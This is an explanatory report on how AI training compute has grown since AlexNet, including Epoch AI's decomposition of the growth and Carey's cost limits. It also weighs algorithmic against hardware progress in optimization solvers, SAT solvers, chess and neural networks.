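OpenAI's chart covers 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. It starts with AlexNet in 2012, and its largest entry is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described in October 2017. The chart measures training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and AlphaGo Zero about 1,860, a 320,000-fold rise in 61 months. Between those two systems, compute doubled every 3.3 months on average, close to the 3.4-month doubling time of OpenAI's fitted line.

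Where a paper described the network fully, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications directly:

training compute = operations to process one example × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data.

The factor of 3 covers both processing an example and learning from it, which takes about twice as much calculation as processing it. For other systems, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the training run, usually assuming that the chips achieved a third of their peak. For AlexNet, which trained on two GPUs for five to six days, this method gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and counting the operations directly gives 0.0054.

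Some entries are much rougher estimates. OpenAI multiplied its figure for Google's 2016 translation system by about 32 to account for a production version that used far more data but passed through it only once. Still, OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. A threefold error in AlphaGo Zero's compute would only change the doubling time from 3.3 months to 3.1 or 3.7, while the choice of systems and years affected it far more.

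### What the comparison leaves out

OpenAI originally gave Moore's law a doubling time of 18 months, in wording that AI Impacts preserved, and later changed it to two years. The correction fixed the rate but kept the comparison. Training compute is a product of four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × length of run.

A developer who rents twice as many of the same chips for twice as long quadruples training compute without any progress in chipmaking. OpenAI attributed the growth in training compute mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

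Press reports tended to drop that explanation. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) compared training compute with the number of transistors per square inch, which it said doubled every 18 months. In 2022 the magazine Discover reported that the "performance" of AI systems had doubled about every six months, well ahead of Moore's law. That figure was for training compute, an input. A model trained with twice the compute is usually better, but the data don't show that it is twice as good.

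### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into its parts, using models that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Component | Yearly factor | Range | Doubling time | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 16 months | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 20 months | 33% |
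| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 24 months | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 | 5.8 months | |

Speed per chip is the component most comparable to Moore's law, and it doubled every two years, the same rate that OpenAI gave for Moore's law. The rest of the growth in training compute came from using more chips and running them for longer. The growth rate of speed per chip depends somewhat on the period, rising from about 1.4 to 1.6 times a year if measured from 2017.

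The growth rates of the three components multiply to 3.65 rather than 4.17 because Epoch AI doesn't have every figure for every model. For the models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year. Utilization, the share of peak speed achieved, may have contributed another factor of 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left it out of the main breakdown.

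Separating this growth into spending and price-performance also requires the price of chips. The number of chips multiplied by the length of the training run grew 2.59 times a year. If chip prices rose 14.8% a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's data center GPUs, the cost of chip time grew about 3.0 times a year and chip speed per dollar only about 1.23 times. Spending would then account for roughly 84% of the growth in training compute. The exact share is uncertain because the two datasets cover different chips and years, but Epoch AI also concludes that most of the growth since 2010 came from increased spending.

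Longer training runs can't contribute a third of the growth forever, because a developer eventually does better by waiting for newer chips and methods. Epoch AI thinks compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. If run length and the other factors stayed the same, compute would grow 2.7 times a year instead of 4.17.

### Carey's argument that spending would run out

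Two months after OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long the trend could remain affordable. He started from a tenfold rise in compute every 0.97 years and a tenfold fall in the price of computing every 4 to 12 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. He set the upper limit for a single experiment at $20 billion for a company, about equal to Amazon's or Google's entire research budget, and at $200 billion for the United States government, or 1% of GDP, a share comparable to the Manhattan Project's.

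Carey concluded that companies could keep up for another 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for five to six. Even hardware that was a thousand times cheaper than expected would extend the trend only to about ten years. His calculation contains a small slip, because he used the number of years per tenfold rise as if it were the number of tenfold rises per year. The cost of the largest run should grow tenfold every

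1 / (1/0.97 − 1/12) = 1.05 years  or  1 / (1/0.97 − 1/4) = 1.28 years,

depending on how fast computing gets cheaper, where Carey had 1.13 and 1.39. The correction brings the limit for companies down to between 3.5 and 4.2 years and doesn't affect his argument.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a House committee in 2018 that OpenAI expected the trend in training compute to continue for five years using only proven hardware. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, a training run in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, would have used about 9 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 4,600 times less.

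Carey was therefore right that the trend would end soon, but it ended long before cost would have forced it to. The largest projects became cheaper for a while. According to published estimates, AlphaGo Zero cost 35 million dollars, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing AlphaStar of 2019 cost 12 million, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 of 2020 cost 4.6 million. Carey had allowed for this by calling his figures upper bounds.

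Spending then grew again, at a rate that budgets could sustain for longer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4, released in July 2025, at around 500 million dollars, a fortieth of Carey's 20-billion-dollar ceiling for companies. If costs keep growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, a single run will reach that ceiling around the middle of 2028. The ceiling now looks too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the AI company Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that covers all its activities.

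Garfinkel noted in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that Brockman had used the trend in the OpenAI data to argue that "near-term AGI" (artificial general intelligence) was plausible, but that the same data could make advanced AI look further away. If recent progress took a 300,000-fold increase in compute, then each further increase yields less progress than observers had assumed, and developers can't repeat an increase of that size every five years. The second point, about repeating the increase, has held up well. The first can't be judged from compute data alone, because it depends on how one measures progress in AI.

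### From 3.4 months to about six

Alex Lyzhov showed in 2021 that training compute for the largest models had fallen far below OpenAI's trend of doubling every 3.4 months. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If the trend had continued, it would have used about 550 times as much.

Lyzhov's comparison overstates the slowdown because it starts from AlphaGo Zero, an outlier that used most of its compute to simulate games for training data. OpenAI's figure overstated the earlier growth because its series peaked with the same program. As a result, growth looked very fast before October 2017 and almost absent afterward.

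A larger dataset helped to settle the matter. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates for 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. (For the years before 2010 the paper gives 20 months in its abstract, 21.3 in its results and 18 in its conclusion, so people citing it can disagree without misquoting.)

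When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2), which is consistent with OpenAI's figure. From then to February 2022 they got 4.5 months. For the two periods together they got 5.7 months, which is slower than either part because the two fitted lines don't meet. The earlier line ends at 10^21 FLOP and the later one starts at 5 × 10^19, a twentieth as much, probably because the later data include many more models of modest size. Chaining the two short-period rates together would therefore overestimate growth over the decade.

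Sevilla and colleagues preferred a different explanation, that a separate class of very large, corporate-funded models appeared around the end of 2015. Compute for this class doubled about every 10 months, while compute for ordinary models kept doubling every six. They first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they said they were not confident in the distinction. Moving the threshold changed the doubling time for large models only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, but the finding of slower growth does depend on including AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, which are at the start of the series.

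### Choosing the years and the models

Epoch AI revisited the question in 2024 with three times as many estimates. It calls models "notable" for their citations, record results, historical importance or wide use, so this group includes influential work done on small budgets. Its "frontier" models were in the top ten by training compute when they were released. The table combines Epoch AI's results with the earlier ones.

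| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all | 2012–2022 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, notable | 2010 to mid-2020 | 3.2 times | 7.2 months |
| Epoch AI, notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
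| Epoch AI, frontier | 2010 to mid-2020 | 6.9 times | 4.3 months |
| Epoch AI, frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, frontier, with the AlphaGo outliers | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times | 7.0 months |
| Epoch AI, frontier, without them | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, notable language models | mid-2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI, ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 5.2 months |

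With data up to mid-2020, estimates of growth in training compute range from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year depending only on how the sample is defined. Over four years, those rates produce growth of about 100-fold and 2,300-fold. Just two programs lower the estimated growth of the frontier series since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

The training compute of language models grew almost as fast as OpenAI's original trend, largely because it started low. Until about 2020, language models were catching up with the biggest systems in other fields, and then their growth slowed to the pace of the frontier as a whole. A forecaster who extended the 9.5-fold rate from the largest language model of the time would have overestimated later growth by assuming that the catch-up would continue.

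Epoch AI tested its preferred growth range of 4 to 5 times a year by projecting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, to GPT-4's release. This gave 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes its estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI's rate would have given about 3 × 10^26, or 15 times that estimate. Epoch AI chose the 4-to-5 range after seeing GPT-4, so this is a consistency check rather than a true forecast. With only data from before GPT-3, it would have had to use a range of 3 to 7 times a year, which contains the right answer but gives a much less precise prediction.

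In November 2026, Epoch AI's latest estimate was still that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. The estimate's 90% confidence interval, a factor of 4 to 6 a year, is equivalent to a doubling time of 4.6 to 6.0 months.

### The afterlife of 3.4 months

Influential reports kept using OpenAI's figure after the trend had ended. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2019 stated that compute had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, although by 2019 the largest training runs had barely grown for two years. Sevilla and colleagues point out that Lohn and Musser used the same rate in 2022 to project the future cost of training. Lohn and Musser were arguing that such growth could not last, and they suspected that it had already slowed.

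The old figure would therefore have led someone expecting rapid progress to predict a thousandfold increase in compute within 2.8 years, when it takes 4.7 years at a 5.7-month doubling time. It would also have led someone who expected costs to halt progress to predict the halt too early by a similar margin.

### Training compute in 2025 and 2026

Estimates for recent models are less certain, and "training compute" has become harder to define. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier generations of GPT had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern.

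Epoch AI's explanation is that developers found a better use for their compute. Language models first learn to predict large amounts of text, which is called pre-training, and then go through post-training, which refines their behavior and problem-solving. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, new post-training methods for "reasoning" models let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model made with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training using the new methods performs as well as an older one made with $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments.

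All these figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Even a final run costing $500 million would be only a tenth of the 2024 figure. It is also unclear how to count a large model that a developer uses to write training data for a smaller one. Including the large model's training compute could raise the smaller model's total many times over.

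The models trained with the most compute are no longer reliably the most capable. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have produced a 56-fold increase. The 5-fold trend describes the largest known models, so it can't be used to infer how much compute went into the most capable ones.

In mid-2026, about a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. If the largest runs had kept growing 5-fold a year, one would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either that growth had slowed or a developer had used more compute than Grok 4 without publishing enough to show it. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, would use more compute than GPT-4.5, but confirming this will require a credible estimate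 of GPT-6's training compute.

Data on chips and data centers are better than data on models, and they show that the capacity for larger training runs is still growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. If the length of runs also kept growing by a factor of 1.53 a year, training compute at the largest site could grow by a factor of 5 a year. If runs stayed the same length, it would grow by a factor of 3.3, unless developers spread each run across several sites.

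Carey questioned whether growth in training compute would remain affordable, but the question now is whether the supply of chips can keep up. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, half the rate of training compute. Leading developers can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their share can rise at most three- to fivefold. Epoch AI argues that their growth would then depend on how fast the whole industry can build, and investment in AI infrastructure was already approaching 1 trillion dollars a year.

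## Whether algorithms improved faster than hardware before deep learning

*Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report by the US President's science advisers, made the well-known claim that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. If that was true of software generally, a forecaster might expect AI, which has benefited from both, to keep improving quickly even if chips stalled. The claim is older than the boom in deep learning (the training of large neural networks), so the evidence for it has to come from other kinds of software, and the report gave figures for only one kind.

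### The 43-million-fold example

The advisers' main example came from Martin Grötschel, a German optimization expert. It concerned linear programming, which means finding the best value of a quantity, such as the cost of a production plan, when the quantity and all the constraints are weighted sums of the variables. One production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to processors and 43,000 to algorithms. Over 15 years, that is a doubling every 18 months for hardware and every 12 months for algorithms.

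The advisers also cited a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain between 1991 and 2008 in mixed-integer programming, where some variables must be whole numbers. They gave no figures for speech recognition, translation or chess, because they found progress there hard to quantify. Their claim about "many areas" therefore rested on two numbers from one field. Retellings made the evidence sound firmer. For example, insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011) credited a study and research by Grötschel, but the advisers had presented a single example that he supplied.

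The timings evidently came from Robert Bixby, the mathematician behind CPLEX and later Gurobi, two leading commercial solvers (programs for these problems). His slides *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby 2015) describe a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. He ran three versions of CPLEX on this model, using the same type of computer, a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds.

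The algorithmic factor of 43,500 is therefore a real measurement, but the 82 years was not measured. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 81.6 years, so someone apparently scaled up the Pentium 4 run by an assumed hardware factor. A 1988 computer probably couldn't have held the model in memory. Koch, Berthold and colleagues recall in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) that Bixby's group used a computer with 512 megabytes in 1999, and that the largest model it could handle had about 1.7 million variables.

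The model was also unusually favorable to algorithms. In a broader review of linear programming from 1987 to 2001, Bixby (2002) credited machines and algorithms equally, with three orders of magnitude each, compared with the 43-to-1 ratio for Grötschel's model. Across 677 models, the average algorithmic speedup from 1997 to 2001 was 2.3-fold, though it exceeded 20-fold for models with more than 500,000 rows. Grötschel's model, with 400,000 constraints, sped up 91-fold between 1997 and 2003. His period also favored algorithms because it ended before a slowdown. Bixby warned in his 2015 slides that linear programming had made little progress since 2004.

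"Algorithms" has a broad meaning here. Bixby's slides note that the method was George Dantzig's primal simplex algorithm, which dates from 1947, so much of the 43,500-fold gain must have come from better ways of carrying out an old method.

### Separating the causes with four runs

A fair comparison needs an old and a new program, each timed on an old and a new machine. Write T(old, new) for the time the old program takes on the new machine, and so on. The total speedup is then

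T(old, old) / T(new, new) = [T(old, old) / T(old, new)] × [T(old, new) / T(new, new)].

The first bracket is the hardware gain measured with the old program, and the second is the software gain measured on the new machine. Upgrading the program before the machine gives an equally exact split:

T(old, old) / T(new, new) = [T(old, old) / T(new, old)] × [T(new, old) / T(new, new)].

The two hardware factors can differ, because programmers write new software for new machines. Speedup is always the product of a hardware term and an algorithm term, as *Big Problems with Big Iron* (2011), a blog essay that repeats Grötschel's example, says, but neither term has to be a fixed number. Bixby's timings cover only the two runs on the new machine, so they can't show whether the software gain would have been the same on a computer from 1988.

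### Logic solvers across twenty years

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested old and new SAT solvers on an old and a new computer, in all four combinations. SAT solvers look for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. The solvers were three from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and the computers were a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

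| Share of formulas solved | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers, average | 46.8% | 95.5% |
| At least one old solver | 43.5% | 62% |
| At least one new solver | 62% | 99% |

On average, new solvers on the old machine slightly outperformed old solvers on the new one. Each pairing solved 124 formulas, counting those that at least one solver in the group could solve. The old solvers on the old machine solved 87, so upgrading either the machine or the solvers added 37. Upgrading both added 111. A third of that improvement therefore came only from combining the two upgrades, and there is no objective way to assign it to hardware or software.

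The choice of solver matters just as much. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the 1999 machine and 76 on the new one, so two decades of hardware progress barely helped it. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition for SAT solvers, went from 77 to 195. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. Someone who compared only these two solvers on the 1999 machine, where they differed by four formulas, would have concluded that software had barely improved.

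They also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style without special hardware tricks, which helps separate the effect of the method from that of the programming quality. Knuth's version of the method dominant in the early 1990s solved six formulas on the old machine and four on the new one. His version of its successor, which learns from failed attempts, solved 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one.

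The experiment had biases in both directions. It limited every solver to one processor core and 512 megabytes of memory, which removed much of the 2019 server's advantage. It also used formulas from a collection that developers had widely used for tuning, which favored the new solvers. The test therefore supports "roughly equal" as a summary, but nothing more exact.

### Optimization solvers from 2001 to 2020

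Koch and colleagues tried to do the same for linear and mixed-integer programming but could complete only three of the four combinations, because they had no current solvers that would run on the old 32-bit computers. To measure the hardware gain, they ran an old version of CPLEX on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7. Across 33 linear models, the i7 was 21 times as fast on average, ranging from 16 to nearly 47. In a second test it was 20 times as fast, but only half that when other work kept the rest of the i7 busy.

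They measured the software gain on the i7 by comparing the fastest old solver for each model with the fastest new one. For models that both generations of solvers could solve within 24 hours, the average gain was about 9-fold in linear programming and 50-fold in mixed-integer programming. The gain from hardware was therefore about twice the gain from algorithms in linear programming, the field of Grötschel's main example, but only 40% of it in mixed-integer programming.

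Part of the software gain came from hardware, because the new solvers could use up to eight threads (streams of work run at once on separate cores), while most of the old ones used only one. For linear programming, the new group also had five solvers and the old group three, and the best of five will tend to beat the best of three even if no program has improved. One of the five was COPT, which Cardinal Operations launched only in 2019, according to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*.

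The hardware in this comparison also improved slowly, since a 20-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling only every 4.6 years. Optimization solvers depend heavily on the speed of a few processor cores, and as of 2020 no leading solver used GPUs. The 50-fold software gain is equivalent to 22% a year. That is faster than the improvement in an Intel processor running one thread, but much slower than the 62% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the speed of hardware that trains neural networks.

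Against this, the averages leave out the most impressive progress. Of 240 standard mixed-integer models, the old solvers couldn't solve 149 within a day even on the i7. (One passage of the article misprints the number as 156.) The new solvers needed an average of 104 seconds for those models. A speedup can't be calculated for them, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken. The usual workaround is to treat an unsolved model as if it had taken the full time limit, or some multiple of it as a penalty. Koch and colleagues showed that this lets an analyst get almost any result from the same runs:

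| Time limit | Unsolved models counted at the limit | At 10 times the limit | At 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 times faster | 226 times | 1,374 times |
| 24 hours | 335 times faster | 1,647 times | 8,125 times |

The choice of models has a similar effect. In an earlier comparison of CPLEX versions from 1997 and 2002, the average speedup on mixed-integer models was about 12-fold, but it was 528-fold for models that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Some of that difference is a selection effect. The models on which the older version did worst include some on which it was merely unlucky, and a new version would look better on these even if it were no better overall.

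### Two speedups from the same solvers

The advisers' figure of 30,000 for mixed-integer programming appears to have the same kind of problem. Bixby's slides report a 29,530-fold improvement from CPLEX 1.2 in 1991 to CPLEX 11.0 in 2007, measured on 1,852 test models. But when the optimization researcher Andrea Lodi compared the same two versions on 1,734 models, he found an average speedup of 67.9, less than 1/400 of Bixby's figure.

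The difference seems to come from how each figure was calculated. Bixby measured the improvement from each version to the next and multiplied the ten results, while Lodi compared the first and last versions directly. Within the 30,000-second limit, the 1991 version solved only 15% of the models and the 2007 version solved 67%. A direct comparison greatly understates the gain if it counts the old version's many failures as 30,000-second solutions. Multiplying the steps reduces that problem because consecutive versions perform more similarly. But if each step's average covers a different set of solvable models, the product isn't the speedup on any particular set.

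Bixby extended his chain to a 2015 version of Gurobi and got a total software speedup of 1.1 million times. He said that a 2015 solver on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than a 1991 solver on a 2015 machine, which implies a hardware gain of around 2,850 times. If Lodi's 67.9 replaced the first part of the chain, the software gain would be only about 2,600 times, and the two combinations would be nearly equal in speed. Lodi's figure is surely too low, so algorithms probably did improve faster than hardware in mixed-integer programming over this period, but nobody has established by how much.

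Hernandez and Brown cited a similar 21-year record from CPLEX and Gurobi as a precedent for gains in neural-network efficiency. They cautioned that the analyst was Gurobi's chief executive, who had an incentive to show large gains, but they also thought the time limits made his estimate conservative. They called the field linear programming, though steady progress over 21 years fits Bixby's account of mixed-integer programming much better.

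### Chess, compilers and other software

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace's study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covered SAT solving, board games, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, operations research and machine learning. Grace found that algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware had. That contradicts the claim that gains from algorithms "vastly exceeded" those from hardware, although she also found that some mixed-integer solvers had roughly doubled in speed each year. Even her range may be too high for software in general, because several of her cases had attracted attention by improving. SAT solvers improved by only 5% to 15% a year in competitions, but faster in surveys that used problems chosen after the fact.

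Chess programs had gained around 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Grace's estimates were noisy but consistent with hardware supplying about half of that gain. *Measuring Hardware Overhang* (2020), a post on LessWrong, tried to separate the causes by estimating how well the modern program Stockfish would play on slower machines. Stockfish running on a 100 MHz personal computer from 1994 would have matched Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The post put the algorithmic gain at about two orders of magnitude of computing power, or ten years of hardware progress. Chess programs based on neural networks did worse on slow hardware, so the estimate depends on which modern program is used.

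Compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, improved far more slowly. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that compiler research doubled the speed of programs every 18 years, a gain of about 4% a year. This rate is now called Proebsting's law. He assumed that 36 years of research had produced the speedup from turning on a compiler's optimizations, about fourfold for typical programs. A modern compiler with its optimizations turned off is only a rough substitute for an old one, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong for compilers to have improved as fast as hardware. Koch and colleagues also judged that newer compilers had little effect on their solvers.

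Progress was uneven even within optimization. GAMS, a software vendor, reported in *Progress in MINLP Solver Technology* (2022) that the solver BARON became about 10 times as fast over roughly 20 years on 87 problems that combine whole-number variables with nonlinear formulas. In slides with the same title as his article, Koch reported very little progress in open-source linear programming solvers. The table converts the main estimates to doubling times.

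| Software | Period | Speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One production-planning model (Bixby) | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 1.0 years |
| Mixed-integer solvers, steps multiplied (Bixby) | 1991–2007 | 29,530 | 1.1 years |
| The same solvers, compared directly (Lodi) | 1991–2007 | 67.9 | 2.6 years |
| Best mixed-integer solvers (Koch and colleagues) | About 20 years | 50 | 3.5 years |
| BARON (GAMS) | About 20 years | 10 | 6.0 years |
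| Best linear solvers (Koch and colleagues) | About 20 years | 9 | 6.3 years |
| Compilers (Proebsting) | 36 years | 4 | 18 years |

Over 15 years, the highest rate compounds to a factor of 43,500 and the lowest to a factor of 1.8. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which reviews some of this literature, finds that algorithmic progress is often equivalent to doubling the available computing power every one to two years. That rate matches the most favorable rows but not the averages from Koch and colleagues, whose article the paper cites.

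### Why the answer changes with problem size

Case studies tend to cover problems where something interesting happened. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) took a broader sample, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. A family contains all the algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. The paper counted an algorithm as an improvement if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the input.

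Just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because the number of steps grew exponentially with problem size in the old method and much more slowly in the new one. The share of families that improved faster than hardware depended on the problem size, n, which is the number of items in the input. Hardware improvement here means the increase in processor speed on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

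| Input size | Median improvement per year | Equivalent doubling time | Families that beat hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 thousand | 6% | 11.9 years | 18% |
| n = 1 million | 15% | 5.0 years | 30% |
| n = 1 billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

Size matters because a better algorithm usually changes how fast the work grows, whereas a faster machine speeds up every input by about the same factor. Searching a list item by item takes up to n steps, but some methods need only about log2 n. The gain is

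n / log2 n,

which is 15 for a hundred items and nearly 4 million for a hundred million. Neither number is the true speedup of the algorithm. The median family overtook hardware only at an input size of about a trillion, so "algorithms beat hardware" was false for the typical family at all three sizes in the table.

Faster machines help little with the hardest problems. If the number of steps doubles with each additional variable, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only ten more variables in the same time. If the number of steps grows with the square of the input size, the same computer can handle an input 32 times as large. This helps explain why 20 years of hardware progress did not increase the number of formulas that Knuth's older SAT method solved.

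Sherry and Thompson criticized the 2010 advisers for generalizing from linear solvers, but their own worst-case measure doesn't suit that field well. The ellipsoid method, long available for linear programming, is guaranteed to take a number of steps that doesn't grow exponentially with problem size. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no version of it has performed satisfactorily in practice, and the great practical successes came from simplex methods that lack the guarantee. A worst-case measure would show a transformative improvement from the ellipsoid method and none from the work behind Bixby's 43,500-fold speedup. It also counts a switch from one exponential method to another as no effective improvement, even if the switch makes many real problems solvable, and it excludes approximate methods.

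The survey is more justified in ignoring fixed multipliers, such as whether an algorithm takes n steps or 4n. When Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full step counts for 65% of the families, the improvements were nearly identical to those calculated without the multipliers. There are exceptions, such as some theoretically faster ways to multiply matrices, whose multipliers are so large that nobody seems to use them.

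Extrapolating from average yearly rates of algorithmic improvement is also risky, because algorithms improve in rare jumps. Finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers took about n³ steps in 1977 and n steps by 1982. For a thousand numbers, that is a millionfold gain. Averaged over 1977 to 2019, the gain is 39% a year, but all of it came in the first five years. No further gain of this kind is possible, because any exact method has to read all n numbers.

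### Whether hardware drives algorithms

Scale-dependent gains are one reason algorithmic progress may depend on hardware. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests another: researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but be unable to explore most of them until computers improve. The essay therefore predicts that algorithms that can divide their work among processors should keep improving while others slow down, because parallel hardware was still speeding up as quickly as before and single processors were not.

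Bixby's records fit the prediction loosely. Progress in linear programming slowed around 2004, the year clock speeds fell below their trend, and the simplex method is hard to run in parallel. Mixed-integer solvers can search many branches of a problem at once, and Gurobi's improved a further 38.6-fold from 2009 to 2015. But linear programming may just have run out of easy improvements by 2004, and two cases from one analyst aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If the essay is right, extrapolating from even an accurate record of past software gains would overestimate the gains to expect after a slowdown in computing.

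## Estimates of algorithmic progress from records of past AI models

Most estimates of algorithmic progress in AI rely on records of past models' dates, training compute and test results, because directly comparing old and new designs is rarely practical for large models. A researcher can time an old optimization solver and a new one on the same problem, but retraining old AI designs at today's scale would be very expensive.

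There are two ways to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from these records. One is to fix a score and track over time the smallest amount of training compute that reaches it. The other is to fit an equation relating performance to compute and date, then calculate how much extra compute would have improved performance as much as a year of better methods did. The fixed-score approach needs several models with nearly equal scores, which are scarce. An equation can use every model in the record, but it gives a wrong answer if the assumed relationship is wrong.

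### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown used a fixed score, but they retrained published designs themselves instead of relying on reported results. Their target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. A network's top five predictions had to include the correct label for 79.1% of the test images. They calculated the total training operations for each design by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images and the number of passes through the data needed to reach the target. AlexNet needed 22 times as many passes as EfficientNet and twice as many operations per pass, which gives the 44-fold reduction.

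They compared this with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law over the same seven years, which is what a doubling every two years produces. The 11 is not part of the 44. A better chip performs each operation more cheaply but doesn't change how many operations a design needs, and the 44 counts only operations. For the cost of training, the two gains multiply:

44 × 11 = 484.

The factor of 44 excludes hardware improvements, so dividing it by 11 to isolate the algorithmic gain would be a mistake. If GPU price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, as Epoch AI estimates, rather than at the rate of Moore's law, the cost falls by a factor of about 320 instead of 484.

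The 44-fold estimate depends on details of the experiment. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its designers had stopped there, the estimated gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the newer networks adjusted their learning rate during training, which often made them look two to four times as efficient without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

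On balance, they thought the 44-fold estimate was too low. The newer networks had little tuning for such an easy target, and the copy of AlexNet probably had better starting weights than the original. The estimate also excludes gains from shorter number formats and better use of GPUs, which is correct if the hardware figure already includes them. A larger omission is AlexNet's own improvement on earlier methods, which a fixed-score comparison misses because it can begin only once some model has reached the score.

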